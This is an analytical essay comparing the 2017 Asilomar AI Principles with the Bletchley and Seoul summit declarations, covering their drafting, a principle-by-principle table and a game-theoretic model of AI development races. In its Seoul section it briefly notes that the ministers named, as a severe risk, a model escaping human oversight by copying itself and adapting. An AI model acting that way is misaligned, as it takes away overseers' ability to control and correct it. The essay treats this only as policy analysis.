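# The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles compared with the Bletchley and Seoul summit declarations

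## The documents: who wrote them and what they are

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should research, build and use artificial intelligence. Participants in a conference at Asilomar, a meeting centre on the Californian coast, agreed on them in January 2017. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 and the Seoul texts of May 2024 are government statements on much the same subject, from the first two international summits on AI safety. None of these documents is legally binding, and together they take less than an hour to read. The Asilomar principles record what AI researchers and company heads wanted in 2017, and comparing them with the later texts is a fairly direct way to find out how much of it governments would endorse six or seven years later.

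*Frontier AI* is the governments' term for highly capable general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI improving AI, so that each improvement speeds up the next.

### The Asilomar conference

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organised the conference. Tegmark (2017), a physicist at MIT, recounts in *Life 3.0*, his popular book on the future of AI, that he started the institute in 2014 with his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Skype programmer Jaan Tallinn and Viktoriya Krakovna, then a graduate student at Harvard. Asilomar was the sequel to the institute's first conference, held in Puerto Rico in January 2015, where nearly everyone signed an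 open letter in favour of AI safety research and Elon Musk announced a donation that came to $10 million.

More than a hundred people attended the Asilomar conference. The programme and guest list in Conn (2017), *Beneficial AI 2017*, include academics such as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Nick Bostrom, as well as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google, Elon Musk, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both at OpenAI at the time. The blogger Scott Alexander, who said he was unqualified to attend, writes in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) that he shared a car from the airport with two computer science professors, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and a UN chemical weapons inspector. The governance panel included people from the American Civil Liberties Union, Human Rights Watch, IARPA (a research agency of the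 US intelligence services) and a United Nations institute on crime and justice, but nobody was at the conference to negotiate on behalf of a state.

The Asilomar Principles began with reports on AI that the US government, Stanford University, the engineers' association IEEE and many others had published by the end of 2016. Lucas Perry of the Future of Life Institute read these reports and collected the opinions in them. His colleagues merged similar ones, cut the bureaucratic padding, and added some views that influential people had voiced only in talks. A month before the conference they sent the list to the participants, whose comments led to heavy revisions. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, told the institute that the result was "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier proposals, which seems a fair description.

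At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles that interested them most and proposed refinements, new principles and, in several cases, competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then polled all the attendees on every version. Each of the 23 final principles had the support of at least 90% of participants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), and some had more than 97%. Tegmark writes that this unexpected level of agreement allowed the organisers to set a high bar, which suggests that they chose the 90% threshold after seeing the results.

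Because of the 90% cutoff, about a dozen of the little over a hundred people in the room could block a principle. One of Tegmark's favourites, a warning against strong assumptions about whether advanced AI would have or need consciousness, failed with 88% even after the drafters replaced "consciousness" with "subjective experience". A rule like this favours sentences that almost nobody objects to, but people can accept the same sentence for quite different reasons. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with principle 19, on not assuming upper limits to future AI capabilities. But he told the institute that it bothered him because he took it to imply that superhuman AI was close, and he worried far more about lost jobs and terrorists. Francesca Rossi of IBM, by contrast, wanted principle 10 to go further. It covers the alignment of "highly autonomous" systems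 with human values, and she would have extended it to systems that work alongside people. Both signed. The 90% figure is therefore good evidence that people agreed on the wording, but rather weaker evidence that they agreed on what it requires.

The final list has three parts. Principles 1 to 5 cover research, including its goals, its funding and cooperation between teams. Principles 6 to 18 cover ethics and values. Principles 19 to 23 cover what the drafters called longer-term issues, including catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement and superintelligence.

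After the conference, the Future of Life Institute opened the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) to anyone who wanted to sign. The list has gathered 5,720 signatures; an earlier tally had 1,200 from AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 from others. The signatories include Hassabis, Musk, Jeff Dean of Google, Tom Gruber of Apple, Stephen Hawking and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Describing the principles as the view of "researchers" is therefore imprecise, since some signatories ran the companies whose conduct the principles addressed.

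That overlap is at the centre of the sharpest criticism of the process. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, trace it to a 1975 meeting on the same site, where about 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, worked out the safety conditions under which research on recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) could go ahead. Biologists remember that meeting as a model of responsible self-regulation. Blue and Hogan think it taught scientists and companies to define the problem among themselves and leave the public to react. They see the same habit in the 2017 conference, with its invited experts, voluntary principles and large role for industry. They have a point about the guest list, but they overreach when they describe ways to circumvent regulation as one of the conference's main themes. The session on law was about how to update legal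 systems and treaties to keep pace with AI, which is closer to seeking regulation than avoiding it.

### *Life 3.0* and the first official endorsement

Tegmark describes the conference in the book's epilogue, which he presents as written on the flight home on 9 January 2017. He prints all 23 principles and treats them as a main reason for his new optimism. He points out that the most alarming word in the Puerto Rico letter two years earlier had been "pitfalls", whereas many leading AI researchers had now endorsed sentences about existential risk and superintelligence.

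He also anticipates the complaint that the principles are platitudes. He admits that some sound that way, but says many have "real teeth", which he shows by negating them. Anyone who declares superintelligence impossible violates principle 19, and anyone who calls research on existential risk from AI a total waste violates principle 21. The test works for opinions, and both of these were respectable in 2017, but it doesn't show that the principles restrict what a company does. A company can accept principle 21, which requires mitigation efforts "commensurate" with the expected impact of a risk, and still decide for itself how much effort that is.

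Tegmark hoped the list would be "a starting point for more detailed discussions" that would eventually lead to sensible strategies and policies. Judging the list by that standard means looking at what governments later did with its ideas.

On 30 August 2018, the California Legislature unanimously adopted *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), a resolution initiated by Assemblyman Kevin Kiley that supports the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and for public policy on it. The Future of Life Institute welcomed the resolution, but its *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) acknowledges that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

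In 2023 California's legislators tried to renew the endorsement with a nearly identical resolution. The Assembly adopted it 74 to 0 on 14 August, eleven weeks before the Bletchley summit. Nine days later the Senate referred it to a committee, and the legislative history in Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) ends there. An analysis for a committee of the California State Assembly suggests that people were not reading the principles closely by then. It credits them with putting people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, though none of the 23 principles mentions corporate profits.

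### Bletchley and Seoul

The summits had a different origin, though some of the same people were involved. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, traces the idea to a House of Lords committee that in 2018 proposed a global summit in London by the end of 2019. Nothing came of the proposal until after ChatGPT was released. In May 2023 the chief executives of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI (Hassabis, Amodei and Altman), who had all been at Asilomar, met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They discussed the severity of existential risk with him and argued that Britain could lead a summit on governing AI. In June Sunak announced that the summit would take place at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had used some of the first electronic computers during the Second World War. He wanted Britain to be the global home of AI safety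 regulation, and he was also looking to technology for economic growth.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) states that the summit's purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. Beforehand, hawks in Sunak's own party opposed inviting China, while his team thought that an agreement without China would mean far less. Nobody was sure that China would accept, but it did. On 1 November 2023, representatives of the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed on the text that the UK government published as the *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined almost a year later.

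Each delegation had to be willing to put its country's name to the whole Bletchley Declaration, with no rule like Asilomar's 90% threshold. The declaration defines frontier AI and extends the term to narrow systems with harmful capabilities. It also sets an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing policies in each country to respond to them.

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit, in Seoul six months later. It produced three government documents, which are easy to confuse. The Australian government's *Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three.

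| Text | Date | Who agreed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024 |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU |
| Seoul Statement of Intent (annex to the Seoul Declaration) | 21 May 2024 | The same leaders |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU |

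The Seoul Declaration is a general text in which heads of government treat safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals, back the new public institutes for AI safety and promise to work through bodies such as the UN and the OECD. Their ten countries, all rich allies or partners, are the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States) plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. The annexed Statement of Intent is about the science of AI safety. In it, the same leaders list steps that their institutes might take together, such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building tests.

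The Seoul Ministerial Statement is the longest and most specific of the summit texts. Its examples of severe risks include a model that gives meaningful help to someone making chemical or biological weapons, and a model that escapes human oversight. One way it could do so is through "autonomous replication and adaptation", which means copying itself and adjusting to obstacles without human help. The ministers also planned to identify thresholds, the levels of risk or capability at which a model is too dangerous without further safeguards.

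China, Brazil and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign this text. Mexico and New Zealand signed for the first time. China's absence matters most, because this is the governments' most detailed statement about dangerous AI and China is one of the two countries that lead in building AI. Ireland's matters least, because it is a member of the EU, which signed. Ritchie and colleagues note that China did not rule out taking part again and went on to sign the text of the next summit, in Paris. At Seoul, a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, was among the first 16 companies to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary industry pledges separate from what the governments agreed.

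### What a non-binding text can do

A treaty creates obligations in international law, usually once states have ratified it. None of these documents does that. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments "affirm", "recognise" and "resolve", and their verb for companies is "encourage". The declaration sets up no inspections or penalties. The nearest thing to a deadline in the Seoul Ministerial Statement is an "ambition" to have proposals on thresholds ready before the summit in France. The Asilomar Principles are blunter in places, using "must" in three principles (13, 21 and 22), but their drafters had even less power to enforce them.

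Texts of this kind can still matter, mostly through what people build on them. The 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA is a hopeful precedent. Its recommendations were also voluntary, but a year later the US National Institutes of Health turned them into guidelines for the research it funded, which gave laboratories a strong reason to comply. Bletchley came with some practical measures. A minister told the UK Parliament about the launch of an AI Safety Institute to test models and a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio, another Asilomar signatory. Countries also agreed to keep meeting, and a government that expects to see the same colleagues in six months has some reason to make progress before then.

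A public promise also gives other people something to quote. When the Future of Life Institute called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, it cited principle 20, on planning for advanced AI with commensurate care, and complained that such planning was not happening. After Bletchley, Peter Kyle, the British opposition's technology spokesman, used the declaration in a similar way, arguing that if the risks were as grave as Sunak had told the public, the companies needed binding rules. His party promised such rules in its 2024 manifesto and won the election, and Kyle became the minister responsible. The government had yet to pass the rules when Ritchie and colleagues published their history in 2025.

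## The 23 principles set against the summit texts

Governments kept five of the 23 Asilomar principles in the Bletchley and Seoul texts, weakened fourteen and dropped four. A principle counts as kept if the same demand appears in at least one summit text, as weakened if its subject appears with a narrower or vaguer duty, and as dropped if nothing corresponds to it. A few principles could reasonably be classified differently, but the weakened group would still be the largest. None of the summit texts mentions the Asilomar principles, so a match is evidence of agreement but not of borrowing.

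### How to read a clause

Comparing the documents by their headings would hide a lot of disagreement, though it would be quicker. Clarke (2019), in *Principles for AI*, did something like this when he merged 30 sets of principles into a list of 50 and gave Asilomar 11 points out of 50, one for each item it reflected at least modestly. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of 84 sets of ethics guidelines, found that many shared headings such as transparency and responsibility but differed on what the words meant, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. A count of headings would treat privacy as the same in Asilomar and Bletchley, but principle 12 gives people a right to control the data they generate, while the Bletchley Declaration only lists "privacy and data protection" among issues that need attention.

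Four questions reveal differences of this kind: whom the clause binds, what they must do, which AI systems it covers, and who checks compliance.

The questions loosely follow a scheme for classifying international agreements. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) rates agreements on three scales: obligation (how firmly the rule binds the parties), precision (how clearly it defines the conduct) and delegation (how much authority a third party, such as a court, has to interpret and apply it). A ban on reckless driving lacks the precision of a 50-mile-per-hour speed limit, but it works because courts decide what counts as reckless. There is often no such court for agreements between states, so governments that accept a vague rule mostly interpret it themselves.

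The Asilomar principles and the summit texts all score close to zero on obligation and delegation. They differ mainly in what their demands are, who is meant to meet them and how precisely they are worded. Abbott and colleagues separate a rule's content from its legal force, and a non-binding declaration can contain exactly the same demand as a treaty, so it makes sense to compare a conference's list with a diplomatic text. But *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) warns that looking only at a country's best-known document can hide both strengths and gaps in its wider policy. "Dropped" therefore means only that a demand is missing from the summit texts, since some governments may well have acted on it elsewhere.

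Abbott and colleagues describe two common ways of softening a commitment. One is to make it depend on circumstances. The UN climate convention, for example, requires countries to limit greenhouse gases, but only after considering their own priorities and circumstances. The other is to use a verb like "endeavor" or "seek to promote", so that a government can comply just by trying. The summit texts use both. "Where appropriate" or "as appropriate" occurs five times in the Bletchley Declaration, which is only a couple of pages long. The Asilomar drafters used fewer qualifiers, although in principle 6 they call for verifiable safety only "where applicable and feasible".

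### Principle 9 as an example

Principle 9 describes the designers and builders of advanced AI as "stakeholders in the moral implications" of its use, misuse and actions, with "a responsibility and opportunity to shape those implications". It clearly binds designers and builders but is much less clear about what they must do, since almost anything a company does will shape the moral implications of its product somehow. The principle doesn't define "advanced", and nobody checks whether designers and builders comply.

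In *Susan Schneider Interview*, Conn (2017) presented a firmer version of the principle to Schneider, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, with "obligation and responsibility" in place of "responsibility and opportunity". This version was probably a draft. Schneider did not object to the wording, but she had no idea how anyone would implement it, especially in countries that did not want to cooperate.

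At Bletchley, governments affirmed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" to make sure it is safe, for example by testing and evaluating it, above all when a system is unusually powerful and could do harm. The declaration defines the systems. Like the Asilomar principles, it provides for no inspector, but governments encourage developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary published soon after the summit, named this emphasis on frontier developers' responsibilities as one of the declaration's strengths.

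Together, the summit texts set expectations for developers that are at least as demanding as those in principle 9, and clearer, so the verdict is unchanged. The Bletchley clause is arguably narrower than the principle, because it leaves out the designer of an ordinary hiring or lending system and replaces "moral implications" with safety. The Seoul Ministerial Statement fills much of that gap by encouraging everyone involved, including the developers and users of current AI, to assess, prevent and remedy harmful effects. The Seoul texts also reduce "particularly strong responsibility" to "particular responsibility", but the leaders' version extends it to organisations that deploy frontier AI as well as those that develop it.

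### All 23 principles

The Bletchley quotations in the table follow the text published by the UK government, and the Seoul quotations follow the Australian government's copy.

| No. | Subject | Nearest wording in the summit texts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research aimed at beneficial AI | Bletchley Declaration: AI "for the good of all" | Weakened |
| 2 | Funding for research on beneficial use | Bletchley Declaration: a "network of scientific research on frontier AI safety" | Weakened |
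| 3 | Exchange between researchers and policymakers | Bletchley Declaration: "the best science available for policy making" | Kept |
| 4 | Cooperation, trust and transparency among researchers and developers | Bletchley Declaration: "increased transparency by private actors" | Weakened |
| 5 | No corner-cutting on safety between rival teams | None | Dropped |
| 6 | Safety throughout a system's life, verifiable where feasible | Bletchley Declaration: "safety must be considered across the AI lifecycle"; "systems for safety testing" | Kept |
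| 7 | Finding out why a system caused harm | Seoul Statement of Intent: "monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" | Weakened |
| 8 | Auditable explanations when AI takes part in judicial decisions | None specific; the Bletchley Declaration lists "justice" among the areas where AI is in use | Dropped |
| 9 | Responsibility of designers and builders | Bletchley Declaration: "a particularly strong responsibility" | Kept |
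| 10 | Goals and behaviour aligned with human values | Bletchley Declaration: "alignment with human intent" | Weakened |
| 11 | Dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity | Bletchley Declaration: "human rights and fundamental freedoms"; Seoul Ministerial Statement: "socio-cultural and linguistic diversity" | Kept |
| 12 | People's right to control their data | Bletchley Declaration: "privacy and data protection" | Weakened |
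| 13 | No unreasonable loss of liberty through AI's use of personal data | Seoul Declaration: "fundamental freedoms and privacy" | Weakened |
| 14 | Benefits for as many people as possible | Seoul Ministerial Statement: "the benefits of AI should be shared equitably" | Kept |
| 15 | Broad sharing of the wealth AI creates | Bletchley Declaration: "inclusive economic growth" | Weakened |
| 16 | Human choice over whether to delegate decisions | Seoul Ministerial Statement: "meaningful human oversight" | Weakened |
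| 17 | Power from advanced AI must not subvert civic processes | Seoul Declaration: "democratic values, the rule of law and human rights" | Weakened |
| 18 | No arms race in lethal autonomous weapons | None | Dropped |
| 19 | No strong assumptions about upper limits on AI | Bletchley Declaration: capabilities are "hard to predict" | Weakened |
| 20 | Planning for a profound change in the history of life | Bletchley Declaration: "a unique moment to act" | Weakened |
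| 21 | Effort in proportion to catastrophic and existential risks | Bletchley Declaration: "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Weakened |
| 22 | Strict control of self-improving and self-replicating AI | Seoul Ministerial Statement: "autonomous replication and adaptation" | Weakened |
| 23 | Superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity | None | Dropped |

### The close calls

Under Principle 15, the economic prosperity created by AI should "be shared broadly". The Seoul ministers want to share AI's benefits equitably, but they never mention income or wealth. Governments kept the principle if those benefits include both, but "weakened" seems the safer verdict.

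Principle 17 partly matches the summit texts, but a strict reader would count it as dropped. The leaders at Seoul called for cooperation to protect democratic values and the rule of law, which is clearly related. But the principle is about the power that comes from controlling advanced AI, and no summit text addresses what the people with that power might do. The principle is hard to classify partly because its wording is loose. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, complained that people disagree about what a healthy society is, so the principle could mean many things. Almost any sentence in favour of democracy will therefore partly match it.

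Principle 19 is the hardest to classify, because it concerns what people should assume about AI's upper limits and doesn't ask anyone to do anything. "Kept" is defensible because governments did not assume a ceiling. They wrote that the capabilities of frontier AI are hard to predict and that their shared understanding must keep up as capabilities increase. "Dropped" is also defensible, because no summit text mentions upper limits. The choice depends on how much the principle demands. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told the Future of Life Institute that AI safety should work like cryptography, where the default is to prepare for the worst case, so people should assume AI will become maximally capable. Governments admitted uncertainty but did not go nearly that far, so "weakened" is a reasonable compromise.

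Principle 22 covers both AI that improves itself and AI that copies itself. The ministers at Seoul named self-copying AI as a possible severe risk, but no summit text mentions AI that improves itself. Anyone who considers recursive self-improvement the main point of the principle would say the summits dropped it.

The totals become seven kept, twelve weakened and four dropped if principles 15 and 19 move up, or five, eleven and seven if 17, 19 and 22 move down. Principle 8 is also a closer call than the table suggests. The Bletchley Declaration acknowledges risks in areas of daily life where AI is used, including justice, and separately lists explainability and human oversight as matters to address. Taken together, those passages could support calling principle 8 weakened, but neither calls for courts to explain anything.

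Principles 17 and 22 would count as dropped without the wording from Seoul, which China did not accept. The phrase about democratic values appears only in the leaders' text, so only ten countries and the EU agreed to it. The Bletchley Declaration is the only summit text China agreed to, and by that text alone, five principles are kept, twelve are weakened and six are dropped. One of the five, principle 11, has a slightly weaker match there, because the reference to cultural diversity also comes from Seoul.

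### What the dropped clauses have in common

Three of the four principles dropped from the summit texts restrain competition or the concentration of power. Under principle 5, rival teams should cooperate so that none of them cuts corners on safety. Under principle 18, states should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Principle 23 rules out building superintelligence for the benefit of one state or organisation. The fourth, principle 8, concerns judicial decisions and is the easiest to argue is still present in the summit texts. Principle 17, which has the strongest case for being counted as a fifth, also concerns power.

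It is easy to find a pattern after the fact in a list of only four clauses. As a rough check, if only principles 5, 17, 18 and 23 count as being about rivalry or power, and governments had dropped four of the 23 principles at random, the chance that at least three came from that group would be a little under 1%. A looser definition that also includes principles 4, 14 and 15, on cooperation and sharing, raises the chance to about 7%. The pattern is therefore probably not an accident, but the calculation can't show whether governments removed these ideas deliberately or never considered them.

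The Asilomar list was fairly cautious about competition. Hibbard welcomed principle 18 but pointed out that it covers only weapons. He expected AI races in business and politics to do serious damage too, through extreme inequality and through companies and campaigns that use AI to manipulate opinion.

### Principles 1, 6, 7 and 11

Principle 1 sets the goal of AI research as "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". The summit texts refer repeatedly to the good of all, but in discussing how people design and use AI, not what researchers should aim for. They also omit the contrast with undirected intelligence, which gave the principle most of its content, since hardly anyone claims to be working on harmful AI. This weakens the principle, though perhaps with little practical effect, because nobody had a way to check whether a research programme was beneficial.

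Governments kept principle 6, on safety. The Bletchley Declaration affirms that people should design, develop, deploy and use AI safely, and its references to safety testing correspond to the principle's call for verification. Its wording, that safety should be "considered across the AI lifecycle", is softer than Asilomar's requirement that systems be safe for as long as they operate. In her interview with Conn, Schneider said she did not see how anyone could verify a superintelligent program that constantly rewrites its own code. Neither text resolves this. Principle 6 requires verification only "where applicable and feasible", which excuses developers in the cases where it is hardest, and the Bletchley Declaration calls for tests without specifying what a system must do to pass.

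Principle 7 requires that people can find out why an AI system caused harm. At Seoul, the ministers included interpretability and explainability among their principles for safety, and the leaders' annex lists monitoring harms and incidents among the steps that countries "may" take. These would help an investigation, but a government can monitor incidents without knowing why any of them happened, so the summit texts weaken the principle. Hibbard thought even the original was much too narrow. He argued that many effects of advanced AI would be too subtle for people to notice, so an inquiry after visible harm would miss them. He wanted developers to disclose the purpose and workings of every advanced system, and he refused to sign the principles without such a clause. The Bletchley signatories asked for "context-appropriate" transparency, which is much less than he wanted.

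Under principle 11, AI should be compatible with human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. The summit texts include all of these except dignity, so the principle is kept. Governments could easily agree to it, because human rights were already a standard part of diplomatic language and the Seoul ministers could refer to existing international law. Hibbard's objection to principles 10 and 11, that people have conflicting interests and disagree about abstract values, applies equally to the governments. Neither the Asilomar list nor the summit texts explain whose values should prevail. Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, for example, both endorsed "human rights and fundamental freedoms" but probably mean different things by the phrase.

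### What governments added

The summit texts also cover a good deal that the Asilomar principles don't, most prominently innovation. The word doesn't appear in any of the 23 principles. The closest is a question in principle 2 about how to increase prosperity through automation without depriving people of resources and purpose. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, innovation is one of three headings, alongside safety and inclusivity. In that section, ministers promised small firms and universities easier access to AI resources, backed protection for intellectual property, and said they would support the use of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) observes that the focus of each summit has largely followed its host's priorities.

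Governments also wrote about regulation, which the Asilomar drafters barely mentioned outside a question in principle 2 about updating legal systems. At Bletchley they recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the think tank CSIS, counts balanced regulation among the declaration's five main principles. This proportionality differs from the "commensurate" efforts of principle 21, under which only the size of the risk determines how much effort is due. The Bletchley approach also aims to maximise the benefits of AI, so a government could accept a larger risk if it expected larger gains.

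References to national circumstances are another addition. They appear twice in the Bletchley Declaration, once where countries might classify AI risks and once where they plan their policies on frontier AI. Abbott and colleagues found the same device in the climate convention. It lets two governments endorse the same sentence and then regulate the same model differently. The Asilomar principles make no allowance for differences between countries, and only principle 23 mentions states.

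In the Seoul texts, governments encouraged developers to consider their use of energy and other resources, and companies to use low-power chips and run environmentally friendly data centres. The Asilomar principles omit this subject, which was normal for the time. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff 2019) compared 21 sets of guidelines and found that only one, a 2018 report from the research institute AI Now, dealt with hidden costs such as energy. But in November 2016, two months before the Asilomar conference, a working group of the Greens in the European Parliament asked for energy-efficient robotics and less waste in a paper included in Clarke's collection.

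The summit texts also add material on fairness between people and between countries. The Bletchley Declaration lists bias mitigation among the issues to address, while none of the 23 principles mentions bias or discrimination. Both summits produced promises to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. Under Principle 14, AI should benefit "as many people as possible", but the principle does not specifically mention poor countries.

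Finally, governments were more concrete about misuse. Principle 21 of the Asilomar list mentions existential risks, so Hagendorff was wrong about Asilomar when he wrote that none of the 21 guidelines he reviewed discussed existential threats. But the only specific misuse on the list is the arms race in autonomous weapons. At Bletchley, governments named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of particular concern. At Seoul, ministers warned that AI could help with chemical and biological weapons, but only in the hands of "non-state actors", such as terrorists. For states, the ministers reaffirmed the existing treaties against such weapons and added no new commitment about AI.

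## Race avoidance

Principle 5, one of the four that governments dropped, is a single sentence: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It applies to teams in companies or universities, but not to the states and investors that may be pressing them to work faster. It covers all AI systems, and nobody checks compliance.

Principle 5 requires laboratories to cooperate "actively", which presumably means talking to competitors and agreeing on something. A laboratory that only keeps its own standards high hasn't complied. Despite the principle's title, "Race Avoidance", it lets teams race as fast as they like if they don't skimp on safety. It doesn't require anyone to slow down, which had become the main subject of debate by 2026.

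The arms race in principle 18 is a separate matter. The Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists one post on whether AI can stay safe while companies race to develop it and another on whether an AI arms race is inevitable.

### Why a careful team might cut corners

Before attending the Asilomar conference, Nick Bostrom co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models how a race to build the first powerful AI could end in disaster. Several teams compete, each with a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions put a team at a disadvantage. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

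A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.6, and both know these numbers. Enmity is 0.5, so each team values the other's success half as much as its own. If A takes full precautions, B can overtake it by reducing its own safety to just under 0.8. That gives B an expected payoff of almost 0.8, compared with 0.5 if it lets A win. A therefore has to cut its safety to 0.4, the point at which B no longer gains from undercutting it. B would have to go below 0.2 to win, and a 20% chance of its own success is worth no more to B than a 40% chance of A's. A wins, as it would have if both had been careful, but the chance of disaster is now 60%.

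Both teams would have preferred full precautions, which would have raised A's expected payoff from 0.4 to 1 and B's from 0.2 to 0.5. That is a good argument for principle 5, but with the same payoffs, goodwill may not be enough. Once A has committed to full precautions, B does better by breaking the agreement, and principle 5 includes no way to detect this.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk when capabilities are random. With μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

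| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. If μ is 4, for example, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only teams with low capability take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to have low capability.

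In this model, teams that know nothing about capabilities, including their own, are never in a more dangerous race than teams that do, and the race is usually much safer. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the enmity between them and on μ.

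The model has one finishing line, after which nothing else matters, whereas real developers have repeatedly overtaken each other. It also fixes each team's capability in advance, so a team can go faster only by being less careful. And it leaves out the benefits of competition. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March 2026 that Americans were "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" and called their leapfrogging a blessing too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Five labs probably are better than two for prices and choice. The model still shows how people who all dislike disasters can make one likely, although its percentages are not forecasts.

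### The reply from testing and thresholds

None of the summit texts mentions a race or competition between developers. The Bletchley Declaration comes closest, citing "the acceleration of investment" in technology as one reason why understanding the risks is urgent, but it does not call for developers to restrain each other in response. The cooperation in these texts is mostly between countries and their safety institutes. Governments encourage developers to take steps that each can take alone, such as testing models and being open about their plans.

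The companies' own text from Seoul comes only slightly closer to addressing race avoidance. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promise to "work toward information sharing" and to contribute to best practice, but they don't say how they will behave when a rival is catching up.

A defender of the summits could reply that common tests and thresholds would reduce racing without anyone having to mention it. This is true in the model. Suppose a rule forces both A and B to keep their safety at 0.9 or above. B can no longer close a gap of 0.2 by lowering its safety, so A can take full precautions, and the risk falls from 60% to zero. The teams don't have to trust each other, as long as the rule is the same for both and someone enforces it.

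The Seoul documents meet neither condition. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. The ministers planned to work on thresholds together, but their plan does not bind anyone to a minimum standard.

Testing also has mixed effects. It could make a race worse by revealing how capable a rival's AI model is, if the theoretical model of the race is right about information, but it makes cheating easier to spot when it reveals how careful the rival has been. The openness that governments asked of developers at Bletchley could produce both kinds of information. The defender's reply therefore describes something that governments could have built on these texts but had not yet agreed to.

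### Company promises about rivals

In its charter of April 2018, fifteen months after Asilomar, OpenAI worried that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building such AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. In the model's terms, this would reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them.

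The charter suggested that a rival's better-than-even chance of success within two years would typically trigger OpenAI's commitment to stop competing with it. But OpenAI would decide whether the rival was that close and whether its values were good enough. By September 2026, Karpf considered Anthropic to be winning the AI race (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026), and OpenAI was still competing with it.

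By 2025, companies were also planning for careless rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its policy on severe risks, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's equivalent policy contained a similar clause in 2025, along with a promise to press the US government for regulation if Anthropic used the clause. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In February 2026, Anthropic went further and separated the precautions it would take regardless of its rivals from a stricter set that it recommended for the whole industry.

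These clauses are hard to reconcile with the three companies' commitment at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The commitment included no exception for what rivals did.

The argument for an exception is that one company's safeguards achieve little once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This is fairly convincing for misuse, such as someone using a model to help make a weapon. It is much weaker for accidents, because each careless developer adds its own risk.

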